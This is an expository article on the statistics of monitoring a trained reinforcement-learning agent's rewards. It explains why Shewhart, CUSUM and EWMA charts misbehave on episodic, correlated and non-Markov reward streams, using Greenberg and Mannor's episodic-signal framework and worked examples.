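# Why monitoring a reinforcement-learning agent differs from ordinary statistical process monitoring

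## What does a control chart assume, and what does a reinforcement-learning agent give it?

Statistical process monitoring is a family of methods for watching a stream of measurements and raising an alarm when their distribution changes. Its main tool is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for manufacturing in the 1920s. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Once the trained agent is in use, its owner, much like a factory manager, worries about whether something has changed for the worse and how soon anyone will notice.

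Some researchers already use control charts to monitor reinforcement-learning agents. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, for example, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) set limits at three standard deviations around signals from trained agents that control a simulated running robot. Whether such limits work as they do in a factory depends on how well an agent's rewards and sensor readings meet the chart's assumptions about the data.

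### Control charts

Lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara give the basic model behind a control chart as x = μ + ε, where each measurement x is a constant mean μ plus a random error ε. A process is in control while it behaves this way. In the MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Shewhart's method, being in control means that every sample comes from the same parent distribution. A jump in the mean, a wider spread or a second hump in the distribution would each put the process out of control.

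The standard charts also need the errors to be independent. Errors that meet both conditions are called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each value comes from the same distribution and knowing some values doesn't help predict the others. Successive rolls of one die are i.i.d. Daily temperatures are neither independent nor identically distributed, because hot days tend to follow hot days and July differs from January. A weaker condition, called the Markov property, holds when the next value depends on the past only through the current value. A gambler's running total is Markov because you need only today's total to forecast tomorrow's, even though successive totals are strongly dependent.

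Analysts rarely know the in-control distribution in advance, so they work in two phases. In Phase I they collect reference data while the process works properly and compute the chart's limits from it. In Phase II they compare live data with those limits. Outside manufacturing, *Integrating Region-Specific SARS-CoV-2 Data for Statistical Wastewater Monitoring* (2025) applies this scheme to traces of the coronavirus in sewage, using a "pseudo" Phase I because the researchers had already gathered the data. Because the reference sample is finite, the limits contain sampling error, which affects the alarms in Phase II. According to *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026), estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even where the average time between alarms increases.

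The Shewhart chart, the simplest design, has a centre line at the in-control mean and a control limit on either side. Any point outside the limits raises an alarm. American practice puts the limits three standard deviations from the mean. For normally distributed data, according to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a point from an in-control process then has a 0.00135 probability of crossing each limit, for a total false-alarm probability of 0.0027.

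The run length is the number of points up to the first alarm, and its mean is the average run length. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, derives this mean for a healthy process. If each point has probability α of a false alarm, the chance that the first m points pass without an alarm is (1 − α)^m. The run length therefore follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/α, which is about 370 when α = 0.0027.

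Each ingredient of that figure comes from an assumption:

- Normality supplies the 0.0027. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, NIST calculates that chance alone breaks the upper 3-sigma limit with probability 0.009, where the intended risk was about 0.001.
- Identical distribution allows one α to serve for every point. If the healthy process has twice the usual standard deviation at some point, the 3-sigma limits lie only 1.5 standard deviations away there, and the false alarm probability at that point is 13%.
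- Independence permits the multiplication. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, work out what remains without it. Whatever the dependence, the chance of an alarm somewhere in the first m points is at most mα, and from this they obtain a guaranteed average run length of (1 + 1/α)/2. For α = 0.0027 that is 186, about half the textbook value, and it still requires that α is correct at every point.

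Run lengths also vary widely around the average of 370. Their distribution is geometric, so the standard deviation nearly equals the mean. By the formula above, the chance of a false alarm is 24% within the first 100 points and 50% within the first 257.

A chart's performance depends on its power as well as its rate of false alarms. Power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when a given change has occurred. The Shewhart chart has little power against small changes because it uses only the latest point. After a shift of one standard deviation, a point falls outside the 3-sigma limits with probability 0.023, so the alarm takes 44 points on average.

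In 1954 E. S. Page proposed accumulating evidence across points instead. His cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, uses z_t, the deviation of point t from the in-control mean in standard deviations, with the sign chosen so that positive values mean trouble. For an agent whose rewards may fall, z_t is the distance of the reward below its normal mean. The chart then tracks the score

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0,

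and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The constant k is usually half the size of the shift one wants to catch. It gives the score a downward drift while the process is in control. The maximum with zero prevents a long run of good values from offsetting a later decline.

In a worked example by Bourazas, ten samples come from an in-control process and ten more follow a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations of the sample mean. No sample falls outside the Shewhart chart's 3-sigma limits. The CUSUM, with k = 0.25 and a threshold of h = 5.597, is at 1.57 after the tenth sample. The next three standardised values, 2.09, 0.99 and 2.90, raise it to 3.40, 4.14 and then 6.79, which is past the threshold. Such quick detection was lucky, because the ten shifted values average 1.38 and the model predicts 0.45. A run-length approximation in the same lecture notes gives a typical delay of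 about 22 samples for this shift. A fairer comparison sets both charts to an average run length of 370 when the process is in control, then shifts the mean by one standard deviation. By the same approximation, a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4.77 takes about 10 points to detect the shift, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart.

The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, follows the same idea by another route. S. W. Roberts introduced it in 1959 under the name of geometric moving average, as Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* recounts. It plots

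E_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)E_{t−1},

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest point. With λ = 0.2, the average has covered two thirds of a sudden shift after five points. Its own random variation is meanwhile only a third of a single point's, because the standard deviation of E_t settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of x_t, and Bourazas sets the control limits at a multiple of this quantity. The square root comes from adding up the variances of the past points with no covariances between them. It is therefore wrong for dependent data. The published CUSUM thresholds have the same weakness, since they too hold for independent values from one fixed distribution.

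Real industrial data often violate these assumptions. *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) explains that measurements become dependent when an instrument samples faster than the process absorbs a disturbance, because neighbouring measurements then share that disturbance. That is a fairly good description of a robot that reports measurements many times per stride.

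### The agent

HalfCheetah, a test environment in the physics simulator MuJoCo, appears repeatedly in research on monitoring. In it, a two-dimensional robot has to run as fast as possible for 1,000 time-steps. At each step the simulator holds a state, which is the positions and velocities of all the body's parts. From the state and the forces applied, it can compute what happens next. The agent receives an observation, which may be the complete state or only the output of a few noisy sensors, and responds with an action, here a set of torques at the joints. The simulator then advances one step and returns a reward, a single number that is forward speed minus a penalty for effort.

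An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run of the task, from a start state until the task ends or reaches its time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. For example, if a healthy robot earns about 2 per step (an invented figure), its return over a 1,000-step episode is about 2,000.

The value function gives, for each state, the average return still to come if the agent follows its policy from there. With a reward of about 2 per step, the value is about 2,000 at the start of a 1,000-step episode and about 200 when a hundred steps remain. Many algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying a reward j steps ahead by γ^j. With γ = 0.99, the value is about 200 at the start and 127 with a hundred steps left. In a task this complex, an agent never has the exact value function, only a value estimate that it learns from experience.

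When the observations don't show the full state, the agent or a separate program called a filter can also estimate the state from past observations. For example, a robot with only position sensors can estimate its speed from its last few positions.

While the agent is learning, its policy changes and its behaviour changes with it. Freezing the policy removes the decisions from the mathematics. Take a state in which the robot is upright, and suppose that its policy pushes off hard with probability 0.8 and gently with probability 0.2. If a hard push leads to a stumble 10% of the time and a gentle one 2% of the time, the robot stumbles from this state with probability 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084. The same averaging works in every state:

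P(next state | state) = Σ over actions of π(action | state) × P(next state | state, action),

where π is the policy. The left-hand side contains no actions. This is why Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, can treat the rewards of a fixed agent as a decision-free random process, with a single joint probability distribution over the rewards of an episode. An analyst can monitor them without recording the actions, just as one can monitor a furnace's temperature without recording what its thermostat does. The price is a poorer diagnosis, because a fall in reward does not by itself distinguish a slippery floor from a worn motor.

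A fixed agent produces an ordinary random process, but that process does not meet the basic chart's assumptions. The chart's model, x = μ + ε, assumes a constant mean μ. A HalfCheetah robot has to get moving at the start of each episode, so its mean reward is not constant. The rewards are not independent either. Greenberg and Mannor measured correlations between them that last for hundreds of steps.

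The rewards don't have to be Markov either, even when the states are. A robot in full stride and a robot about to trip may earn the same reward at the current step. Earlier rewards may help tell the two apart, and so help predict the next reward even when the current one is known.

### The monitoring problem

Greenberg and Mannor start with a trained agent whose policy is fixed, though not necessarily optimal. Their reference dataset, the counterpart of Phase I data, contains the agent's rewards from many episodes in which it worked properly. For HalfCheetah, they used 10,000 episodes.

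They then pose the problem in two forms. In the individual test, the agent runs for some number of steps, possibly fewer than one episode, in an environment that may have changed, and the test must decide whether the rewards are lower than before. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm must not exceed a chosen α. In the sequential test, the agent keeps running, its rewards begin to deteriorate at an unknown moment, and the test should raise an alarm as soon as possible after that. The limit on false alarms now covers a whole period. In the HalfCheetah experiments, it is a 5% chance of any false alarm in 50 healthy episodes. By comparison, a factory Shewhart chart with 3-sigma limits on each reward would raise at least one false alarm in 93% of healthy 1,000-step episodes, even if the rewards were normal and i.i.d.

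Greenberg and Mannor assume that episodes, rather than steps, are independent and identically distributed. Each episode starts from a new random initial state, and within it the rewards may depend on one another and their distribution may change in any way. They call such a sequence of rewards an episodic signal. An analyst could respect this assumption by testing each episode's return after the episode ends, but that may take too long. Greenberg and Mannor point out that training can take millions of episodes, whereas a monitor should often detect changes within tens of episodes and critical failures within less than one.

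The urgency comes from the intended uses. In a plain-language account of the work, Greenberg gives the examples of autonomous driving and automatic insulin injection, where developers train, freeze and test the agent before releasing it. When the alarm sounds, a human driver takes over or the patient goes to a doctor, and the agent should not start experimenting.

Research on agents that adapt to change also uses change detection, but its purpose is to help the agent adapt. In *DARLING* (2026), an algorithm for learning in changing environments, the agent picks actions uniformly at random during calibration periods to gather data for its detector. When the detector finds a change, the algorithm resets the learner and clears the histories. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates detection, which establishes whether a change has occurred,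 from adaptation, which determines the response. Monitoring involves only detection, and the monitor must also leave the agent's behaviour alone. For example, it cannot make a car carrying a passenger steer at random to gather data.

*Position* (2026) argues that most agents whose performance can be measured in use should never stop learning, because the world, users' preferences and the rules all change after release. It accepts frozen policies where the environment lies within the agent's capacity and resources. The monitoring problem remains for any system that developers do freeze. If they later update the policy, the distribution of the rewards changes and the reference dataset no longer describes the current agent.

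Rewards may also be missing after release. A simulator supplies a reward at every step, but a warehouse robot has one only if somebody has built a way to measure it. Hafez and colleagues designed their monitor to use only observations and actions, partly because a monitor often cannot access the internals of an agent that another company supplies. The table lists the signals that a monitor might use.

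| Signal | Who or what computes it | Available after deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The simulator during training; in the field, a measuring system that the operator has to build | Only where such a system exists |
| Observation | The agent's sensors, or the simulator | Yes, because the policy needs it to act; the monitor needs a copy |
| State estimate | A filter or the agent itself, from past observations | Only if the system computes one and the monitor has access to it |
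| Value estimate | A model that many algorithms train alongside the policy | Often not: many policies can act without it, and reading it requires access to the agent's internals |

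## How do rewards depend on one another within an episode?

A fixed agent's rewards need not be identically distributed, independent or Markov. These properties can fail for different reasons, and one can fail without the others.

Rewards can depend on one another even in a simple model. In this invented example, a robot receives a reward of 2 per step when its gait is steady and 1 when it is uneven. At each step, a steady gait turns uneven with probability 0.002, and an uneven gait becomes steady again with probability 0.008. These probabilities never change. In the long run, the robot spends 0.002/(0.002 + 0.008), or 20%, of its time in the uneven gait.

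### Resets and phases

Let every episode begin with a steady gait. After t steps, the probability of an uneven gait is

p_t = 0.2 × (1 − 0.99^t),

where 0.99 is 1 − 0.002 − 0.008. The mean reward is 2 − p_t, which falls from 2 at the start to 1.92 after 50 steps and 1.87 after 100, and then creeps towards 1.80. The variance, p_t(1 − p_t), grows more than eightfold, from 0.019 after ten steps to 0.16 at the end of a long episode. Only the reset makes the step number matter. If the robot began each episode with a 20% chance of an uneven gait, every step would have the same distribution.

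Something similar holds for a broad class of tasks. In the standard model of a reinforcement-learning task, the Markov decision process, the states of a fixed agent form a Markov chain (a sequence with the Markov property). Under some further conditions, the influence of the starting state gradually fades and the chain settles into a stationary distribution, one that stays the same from step to step. Greenberg and Mannor point out that this may take a long time compared with an episode. In the gait model, p_t takes 300 steps to come within 5% of its limit, which is early in a 1,000-step episode but longer than an entire 200-step episode.

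Researchers cut each of 10,000 HalfCheetah reference episodes into 40 intervals of 25 steps and averaged the rewards within each interval. They then calculated the mean and variance of each interval's averages across the episodes. The variance keeps changing and does not appear to settle before the episode ends, and the noisiest intervals come late. Because this agent's rewards never seem to become stationary, the common simulation practice of discarding a warm-up period and treating the rest as stationary does not seem to suit them.

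Other tasks pass through distinct phases. In Pendulum, a motor must swing a pole upright and hold it there for the rest of a 200-step episode. The reward penalizes mostly the pole's angle and speed, and to a lesser extent the force used. Greenberg and Mannor estimated the reward distribution from 3,000 episodes, in intervals of ten steps, and found that the variances of different steps can differ by up to five orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 300 in standard deviation.

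The size of that ratio makes sense given how the penalty is calculated. The angle part is the square of the angle in radians, so it is π² ≈ 9.9 per step when the pole hangs straight down and 0.0025 when the pole leans 0.05 radians (about three degrees) from upright. Since the pole starts at a random angle, the early rewards vary a great deal between episodes. Once the agent has the pole balanced, it probably earns nearly the same reward every time. A drop of 0.1 would then be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation during the swing-up but obvious a hundred steps later, and a chart with one pair of limits treats both drops the same way.

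### Disturbances that last

An uneven gait in the invented model lasts 125 steps on average, so a low reward now makes low rewards more likely for some time. Late in a long episode, a robot with an uneven gait has a 49% chance of an uneven gait 100 steps later, compared with 20% if nothing is known about the robot. Real bodies behave similarly. A stumble changes the robot's positions and velocities, which carry over into the next state, so one stumble may lower rewards for many steps while the robot regains its speed.

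The correlation between the rewards at steps s and s + k in this model is

0.99^k × √(v_s / v_{s+k}),

where v_s is the variance at step s. Between steps 25 and 125 it is 0.22, and between steps 800 and 900 it is 0.37. The lag is 100 in both cases. The early correlation is weaker because at step 25 nearly every robot still has a steady gait, so the rewards differ little between episodes and the reward at that step carries little information about what comes later.

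Analysts of time series usually summarise dependence with an autocorrelation function, which gives the correlation at each lag regardless of where in the series the lag begins. One popular model, the simple autoregressive model, makes each value a fixed fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise, so the correlation at lag k is φ^k. In HalfCheetah, the long correlations depend on the starting step as well as the lag. Greenberg and Mannor conclude that neither an autocorrelation function nor the simple autoregressive model can describe this structure. They also used 5,000 episodes of 200 steps from Humanoid, in which a simulated person has to walk without falling, and those rewards were also clearly neither independent nor identically distributed.

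With 10,000 episodes, the sampling error of a correlation near zero is only about 0.01, so chance is a poor explanation for the correlations at long lags. But these are correlations between averages over 25 steps, and averaging can make a correlation larger. Suppose that some lasting feature of each episode, such as how cleanly the robot got going, shifts all of the episode's rewards by the same amount. Suppose also that this shift has variance 1 across episodes, and that each reward has independent noise with variance 25. Two single rewards then have a correlation of 1/26, about 0.04, at every lag. Averaging over 25 steps cuts the variance of the noise to 1 but doesn't change the shift, so the correlation between two interval averages is 0.5. The HalfCheetah measurements therefore show that dependence reaches across hundreds of steps, but two individual rewards that far apart may be much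 more weakly correlated than the averages are.

### Rewards that hide the state

Rewards can be correlated over many steps and still have the Markov property. In the gait model, a reward of 2 means a steady gait and a reward of 1 means an uneven one. The current reward therefore identifies the current state, and forecasting the next reward requires nothing else. This makes the rewards Markov even though a disturbance lasts for over a hundred steps.

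Suppose a system moves through three states in a fixed cycle, from A to B to C and back to A. It earns 0 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C, and each episode is equally likely to start in any of the three. The states are Markov because the current state determines the next one. If you see only the rewards and the current one is 0, the system is equally likely to be in A or B, so the next reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if the previous reward was 1, the system has just left C and must be in A, so the next reward will be 0. If the previous reward was 0, the system must be in B, so the next reward will be 1. The previous reward therefore helps predict the next one even when the current one is known, which the Markov property rules out.

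Because the starting state is random, past rewards give a monitor information about the current state that the step number does not. If every episode began in A, the step number alone would determine the state.

In this cycle, two past rewards are enough for a perfect forecast. A cycle of ten states that gives a reward only in the last one would require up to nine. Mathematicians have long studied such processes as functions of a Markov chain. Harris (1955), in *On Chains of Infinite Order*, divides the states of a chain into groups and records only which group the chain is in. He calls the result a grouped Markov chain, notes that it is in general not Markovian, and places it in a wider class of processes whose future can depend on their complete past. He also shows how to restore the Markov property by storing the whole past in one number. If rewards are 0 or 1, they are written after a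 binary point, latest first, so a history that reads 0, 0, 1 from the latest reward backwards gives a number that begins 0.001. The sequence of these numbers is Markov because each one contains all the earlier rewards.

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called a Markov chain lumpable if grouping its states preserves the Markov property, and they found a condition for this that is easy to check. As *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates it, all states within a group must have the same probability of moving into any given group. The A, B, C cycle fails this condition. A and B belong to the same group, since both pay 0, but A moves to the paying group with probability 0 and B with probability 1. The paper's example of a chain that meets the condition is Kemeny and Snell's weather in the Land of Oz, where rain and snow can be merged into "bad" weather. A nice day follows either of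 them with probability 1/4, so knowing whether today's bad weather is rain or snow doesn't help forecast nice or bad weather.

Noise in the rewards can also hide the state. If, in the example of the two gaits, a steady gait earns 1 instead of 2 in 10% of its steps, and an uneven gait earns 1 in 70% of its steps and 2 in the rest, then a reward of 1 only suggests an uneven gait. Late in an episode, the probability that a 1 is followed by another 1 is 0.65 if the reward before it was also 1, and 0.32 if that reward was 2. Rewards from further back would also improve the forecast.

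This is a hidden Markov process. *Joint universal lossy coding and identification of stationary mixing sources* (2009) defines such a process as an unobserved Markov chain and a series of observations, each of which depends only on the chain's current state. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) notes that this construction generates the same class of processes as a grouped chain, even though the observations here are random given the state. The two are equivalent because the noise can be moved into the state. The noisy gait model then becomes a chain with four states (steady with a reward of 2, steady with 1, uneven with 2, uneven with 1), and the reward is again a deterministic function of the state.

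Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, studied such a chain. It has four states, but an observer sees only 0 or 1, with two states behind each symbol. They asked how far the observed sequence determines the hidden transition probabilities. They assumed that the two states behind each symbol differ in their probability of producing a 0 next, so Kemeny and Snell's condition fails.

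The condition usually fails because it demands exact equality between probabilities, and a slight change to one of them usually destroys it. According to *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012), Leonid Gurvits and James Ledoux proved that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense", meaning that every neighbourhood of chains, however small, has a part that contains no lumpable chain. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) likewise says that cases where the last k observations are enough are rare, for any fixed k. The A, B, C cycle is one of these cases, with k = 2. Trivially, the rewards are always Markov if every state gives a different reward or if all states give the same one.

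A grouping that does not produce a chain with limited memory exactly may still come close. The same 2016 paper looks for such groupings, and for some purposes they are good enough. But in an early application to weather records, Fox and Rubin (1968), in *Functions of Processes with Markovian States*, found that a Markov chain did not fit four categories of cloud cover over Boston, even when its transition probabilities could change over time. A chain with eight hidden states, two behind each category, fitted the data very well.

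The measured correlations don't show whether HalfCheetah's rewards are Markov, because the first gait model has long correlations even though its rewards are Markov. Averaging over 25 steps makes it even harder to tell. The task itself gives a better reason to doubt that they are Markov, since the reward reduces the robot's whole state and action to a single number. *On the Rate of Information Loss in Memoryless Systems* (2013) extends a version of Kemeny and Snell's condition to continuous values, where less is known. Applied to the robot, this condition would require all situations with the same current reward to give the same distribution for the next reward, regardless of how the legs are placed, which is very unlikely. A monitor that doesn't assume the rewards are Markov still works if they are, though it has to estimate more quantities from its reference data.

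### Reward functions with a memory

In research on "non-Markovian rewards", the reward function (the rule that assigns a reward) usually depends on the past. In the A, B, C cycle it depends only on the current state, although the sequence of rewards isn't Markov. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the reward can't be determined from it.

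Formally, the reward function becomes r: (S × A)* → ℝ, as *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) writes it, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions and the star means a sequence of any length. The function takes the whole history of states and actions and returns a number. The rest of the decision process stays the same. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) justifies the extension by noting that some tasks cannot be expressed with a Markovian reward. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that non-Markovian tasks are arguably the norm in practice, since people often describe a task as a series of milestones, but this is a judgement not based on a count of tasks. HalfCheetah and Pendulum are not such tasks, because their reward functions need no memory.

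The usual remedy is a reward machine, a small automaton that keeps track of the relevant history. For the coffee robot it needs two states, "no order" and "order waiting". A request moves it to "order waiting". A delivery then earns a reward of 1 and moves it back to "no order", while a delivery without an order earns nothing. The reward now depends only on what happens at the current step and the automaton's state, so a standard learning algorithm can be used if it is given the automaton's state along with the environment's. An ordinary reward machine gives fixed rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) replaces them with probability distributions to handle cases such as a mining task where ore purity and market price vary.

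This solves the learner's problem but not the monitor's, because the monitor observes the rewards and not the automaton. A reward of 0 may mean that nobody wants coffee or that an order is waiting, and the time since the last nonzero reward helps to tell which. As in the A, B, C cycle, the combined state is Markov and the rewards are a function of it.

A reward function with memory can even produce independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) rewards. Suppose the state at each step is a fresh toss of a fair coin, and the reward is 1 if the toss differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise. Computing the reward requires remembering the previous toss, but from the second step on, the rewards are themselves independent tosses of a fair coin, so a control chart for i.i.d. data would suit them. Someone monitoring an agent therefore can't infer how the reward sequence will behave just from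 knowing that the task has non-Markovian rewards, in the sense used in this literature.

### The episodic signal

The episodic signal, in which only whole episodes have to be i.i.d., is Greenberg and Mannor's answer to all three failures. Suppose that a monitor has received n rewards from episodes of length T. Write n = KT + τ0, where K is the number of complete episodes and τ0 the number of steps in the last, possibly unfinished one. After 2,300 steps of HalfCheetah, for example, K is 2 and τ0 is 300. The rewards form an episodic signal if their joint probability density factorises as

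f(x_1, …, x_n) = [ ∏ f_T(x_{kT+1}, …, x_{kT+T}), for k = 0 to K − 1 ] × f_{τ0}(x_{KT+1}, …, x_n).

Here f_T is the joint density of the T rewards in a complete episode, and f_{τ0} is the joint density of the first τ0 rewards in an episode. If the rewards are discrete, probabilities replace densities. The densities of different episodes are multiplied because the episodes are independent, and f_T is the same for each complete episode because the episodes are identically distributed. f_T accounts for phases, lasting disturbances and hidden states without the analyst needing to know what they are.

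Later calculations rely mostly on two summaries of f_T. The vector μ0 lists the mean reward at each of the T steps. The within-episode covariance Σ0 is a T by T matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance between the rewards at steps i and j, with the variances on the diagonal. Together they determine the means and covariances of the entire stream. The mean reward at any time is the entry of μ0 for that step of the episode, so the means repeat with period T. The covariance of two rewards is the corresponding entry of Σ0 if they belong to the same episode, and zero otherwise.

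Take the A, B, C cycle with a random start, and stop each episode after two steps. Each reward has mean 1/3 and variance 2/9. The two rewards of an episode are never both 1, which makes their covariance −1/9. For a stream of five rewards, two complete episodes and the first step of another, the covariance matrix multiplied by 9 is

```
 2  −1   0   0   0
−1   2   0   0   0
 0   0   2  −1   0
 0   0  −1   2   0
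 0   0   0   0   2
```

Copies of Σ0 run down the diagonal of the covariance matrix, with the last one cropped, and all other entries are zero. The second and third rewards are consecutive but have zero covariance because a reset separates them. Greenberg and Mannor can therefore treat one long series as repeated draws of a T-dimensional vector, the last of which may be incomplete.

Σ0 describes only linear relations between the rewards at pairs of steps. For example, an episode might have three rewards, where the first two are independent tosses of a fair coin, scored 0 or 1, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The covariance between any two of these rewards is zero, even though the first two determine the third. If rewards were jointly normal, μ0 and Σ0 would determine their whole distribution, but Greenberg and Mannor found that the rewards in all of their environments are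 clearly not normal.

The matrix must also be estimated from data. For an episode of 1,000 steps, it has 500,500 distinct entries, and an estimate from 1,000 episodes or fewer has no inverse. Using 40 interval averages reduces the number of entries to 820, which is the main reason the HalfCheetah figures come in blocks of 25 steps. Greenberg and Mannor mention that setting the correlations between distant steps to zero also leaves fewer entries to estimate. In HalfCheetah, those steps would have to be many hundreds of steps apart.

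The definition puts few restrictions on the steps within an episode, but it requires the episodes to be independent and identically distributed. That requirement can fail in practice, for instance when a part wears out gradually. Every episode must also have the same length T, and the time at which each one begins must be known. A walking robot whose episode ends when it falls doesn't fit unless someone decides how to fill in the missing steps. An episode doesn't have to be short or end in a reset, however. Greenberg and Mannor point out that a system that runs continuously for its whole life can count as a single episode, provided that the analyst has records from other copies of the system and keeps the number of covariances manageable.

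The tests that Greenberg and Mannor build on the definition also require Σ0 to have an inverse. If the A, B, C cycle runs for three steps instead of two, every episode visits each state once and earns a return of exactly 1. The return then has zero variance, so Σ0 has no inverse and the formulas can't be applied. Yet monitoring is easy in this case, because a single episode with any other return proves that something has changed.

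## What goes wrong when a standard chart is run on these rewards?

An operator who ignores the episodic structure might run a standard chart on the rewards, with limits computed as if the rewards were i.i.d. If neighbouring rewards are positively correlated, a chart of averages will then raise far too many false alarms, while a chart of single rewards may raise no more than usual.

### Averages of dependent rewards

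The mean of n independent values with variance σ² has variance σ²/n. For dependent values, the variance of the sum is the total of all n² entries in their covariance matrix. The diagonal contributes nσ². If the correlation ρ_k depends only on the lag k, there are n − k pairs of values at that lag, and each pair appears twice in the matrix. Dividing the total by n² gives

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (2/n) × Σ (n − k)ρ_k, for k = 1 to n − 1].

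In the simple autoregressive model, usually written AR(1), the correlation ρ_k is φ^k. Nguyen, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart*, use the formula in this form. When n is large, (n − k)/n is close to 1 for every lag that matters, so the bracket approaches 1 + 2(φ + φ² + …). Summing the series gives the long-run variance

Var(mean) ≈ (σ²/n) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

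At φ = 0.5 this is three times the variance under independence. A chart that assumes independence puts its limits at 3σ/√n, which is 3/√3, or 1.73, standard deviations of the mean. A normally distributed mean falls outside them about 8% of the time, instead of the intended 0.27%. At φ = 0.9 the variance is 19 times the variance under independence, the limits are 0.69 standard deviations away, and the false alarm rate is 49%. The long-run formula somewhat overstates these rates for short averages. For means of 25 values, the exact formula gives 7.5% at φ = 0.5 and 39% at φ = 0.9.

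The problem is worse for the invented robot with two gaits. Late in a long episode, its rewards have correlation 0.99^k at lag k, so the variance of a mean of 100 rewards is about 73 times what it would be if the rewards were independent. That mean is about as precise as a mean of 1.4 independent rewards.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. At φ = −0.5 the variance falls to a third, and the supposed 3-sigma limits lie 5.2 standard deviations from the mean. The chart then gives almost no false alarms but misses changes it could have caught.

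### Single rewards

A chart of single rewards avoids the errors that come from averaging. If its limits lie three true standard deviations from the mean, a normally distributed reward crosses them with probability 0.0027 however strongly it depends on neighbouring rewards, because that probability depends only on the distribution of a single reward. The dependence does change the timing of alarms. At φ = 0.9, a reward that crosses a limit is followed by another crossing about 45% of the time, so alarms come in clusters with longer quiet stretches between them.

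The average run length measures only the wait for the first alarm, so clustered alarms make it longer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues, in *The Parameter Selection and Average Run Length Computation for EWMA Control Charts*, simulated AR(1) data with 10,000 runs per setting. At φ = 0.75, 3-sigma limits on single points gave an in-control average run length of 500, compared with 370 for independent data. At φ = 0.9, it was between 500 and 1,000, according to their figures. Mulder, Morris and Martin (2003), in *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts*, calculated that the average returns to 370 if the limits are narrowed to 2.98 standard deviations at φ = 0.5 and 2.71 at φ = 0.9.

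Fifty healthy HalfCheetah episodes contain 50,000 rewards, so even with an average run length of 1,000, the chart would raise dozens of separate false alarms. Clustering also makes a common safeguard less effective, which is to wait for a second crossing before acting. Two given consecutive points both fall outside the limits about seven times in a million when the data are independent, but about 1,200 times in a million when φ = 0.9.

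All of this assumes the chart uses the true standard deviation, σ. Charts of single measurements often estimate it from moving ranges, the absolute differences between neighbouring values. For independent normal data, the average moving range is 1.128σ, so dividing it by 1.128 gives an estimate of σ. This method is useful because a slow drift in the reference data hardly affects it. But on AR(1) data, the variance of a difference between neighbours is 2σ²(1 − φ), so the method estimates σ√(1 − φ) instead of σ.

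The limits shrink by the same factor. They lie 2.12 true standard deviations from the mean at φ = 0.5, where 3.4% of healthy points cross them, and 0.95 at φ = 0.9, where 34% do. An analyst with thousands of reference episodes can avoid this narrowing by comparing the same step across episodes, but software that applies the usual method to one long series of rewards will still set the limits too close to the mean.

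### Steps with different means and variances

Unequal variances cause trouble even when the rewards are independent. Suppose the rewards at every step of an episode have the same mean, but their standard deviation is 1 at half the steps and 10 at the other half. The pooled variance is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5, so the pooled standard deviation is 7.1 and the 3-sigma limits lie 21.3 from the mean.

For the quiet steps, the control limits lie 21.3 standard deviations from the center line. The reward could fall by 10, an enormous change for those steps, and the chart would almost certainly not signal. For the noisy steps, the limits lie only 2.13 standard deviations away, and 3.3% of healthy points cross them. An episode with a hundred noisy steps will produce about three false alarms.

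The false-alarm rate on noisy steps rises when those steps become rarer, but hardly rises when they become even noisier, because the limits widen with the noise. If a share p of the steps supplies nearly all the variance, the limits lie 3√p of those steps' standard deviations from the mean. When a tenth of the steps are noisy, the limits are 0.95 of those standard deviations away, and each noisy step raises a false alarm with probability 34%. Pendulum may be such a case, since most of its noise is in the swing-up.

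A changing mean can be worse, particularly for a CUSUM. A healthy robot's rewards might average one standard deviation below their overall mean for the first 20 steps, while it gets moving. With k = 0.5, the CUSUM's score would then rise by 0.5 per step on average and pass the threshold of 4.77 after about ten steps, so the chart would raise a false alarm near the start of almost every episode.

The obvious fix is to standardize the reward at each step of the episode, using that step's mean and standard deviation from the reference episodes. This is easy to do and gives every step mean 0 and variance 1, so limits on single points have the right width if the rewards are normal. However, the rewards are still correlated across steps, and the correlation at a given lag still depends on where in the episode the lag begins, because rescaling doesn't change correlations.

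### CUSUM and EWMA charts

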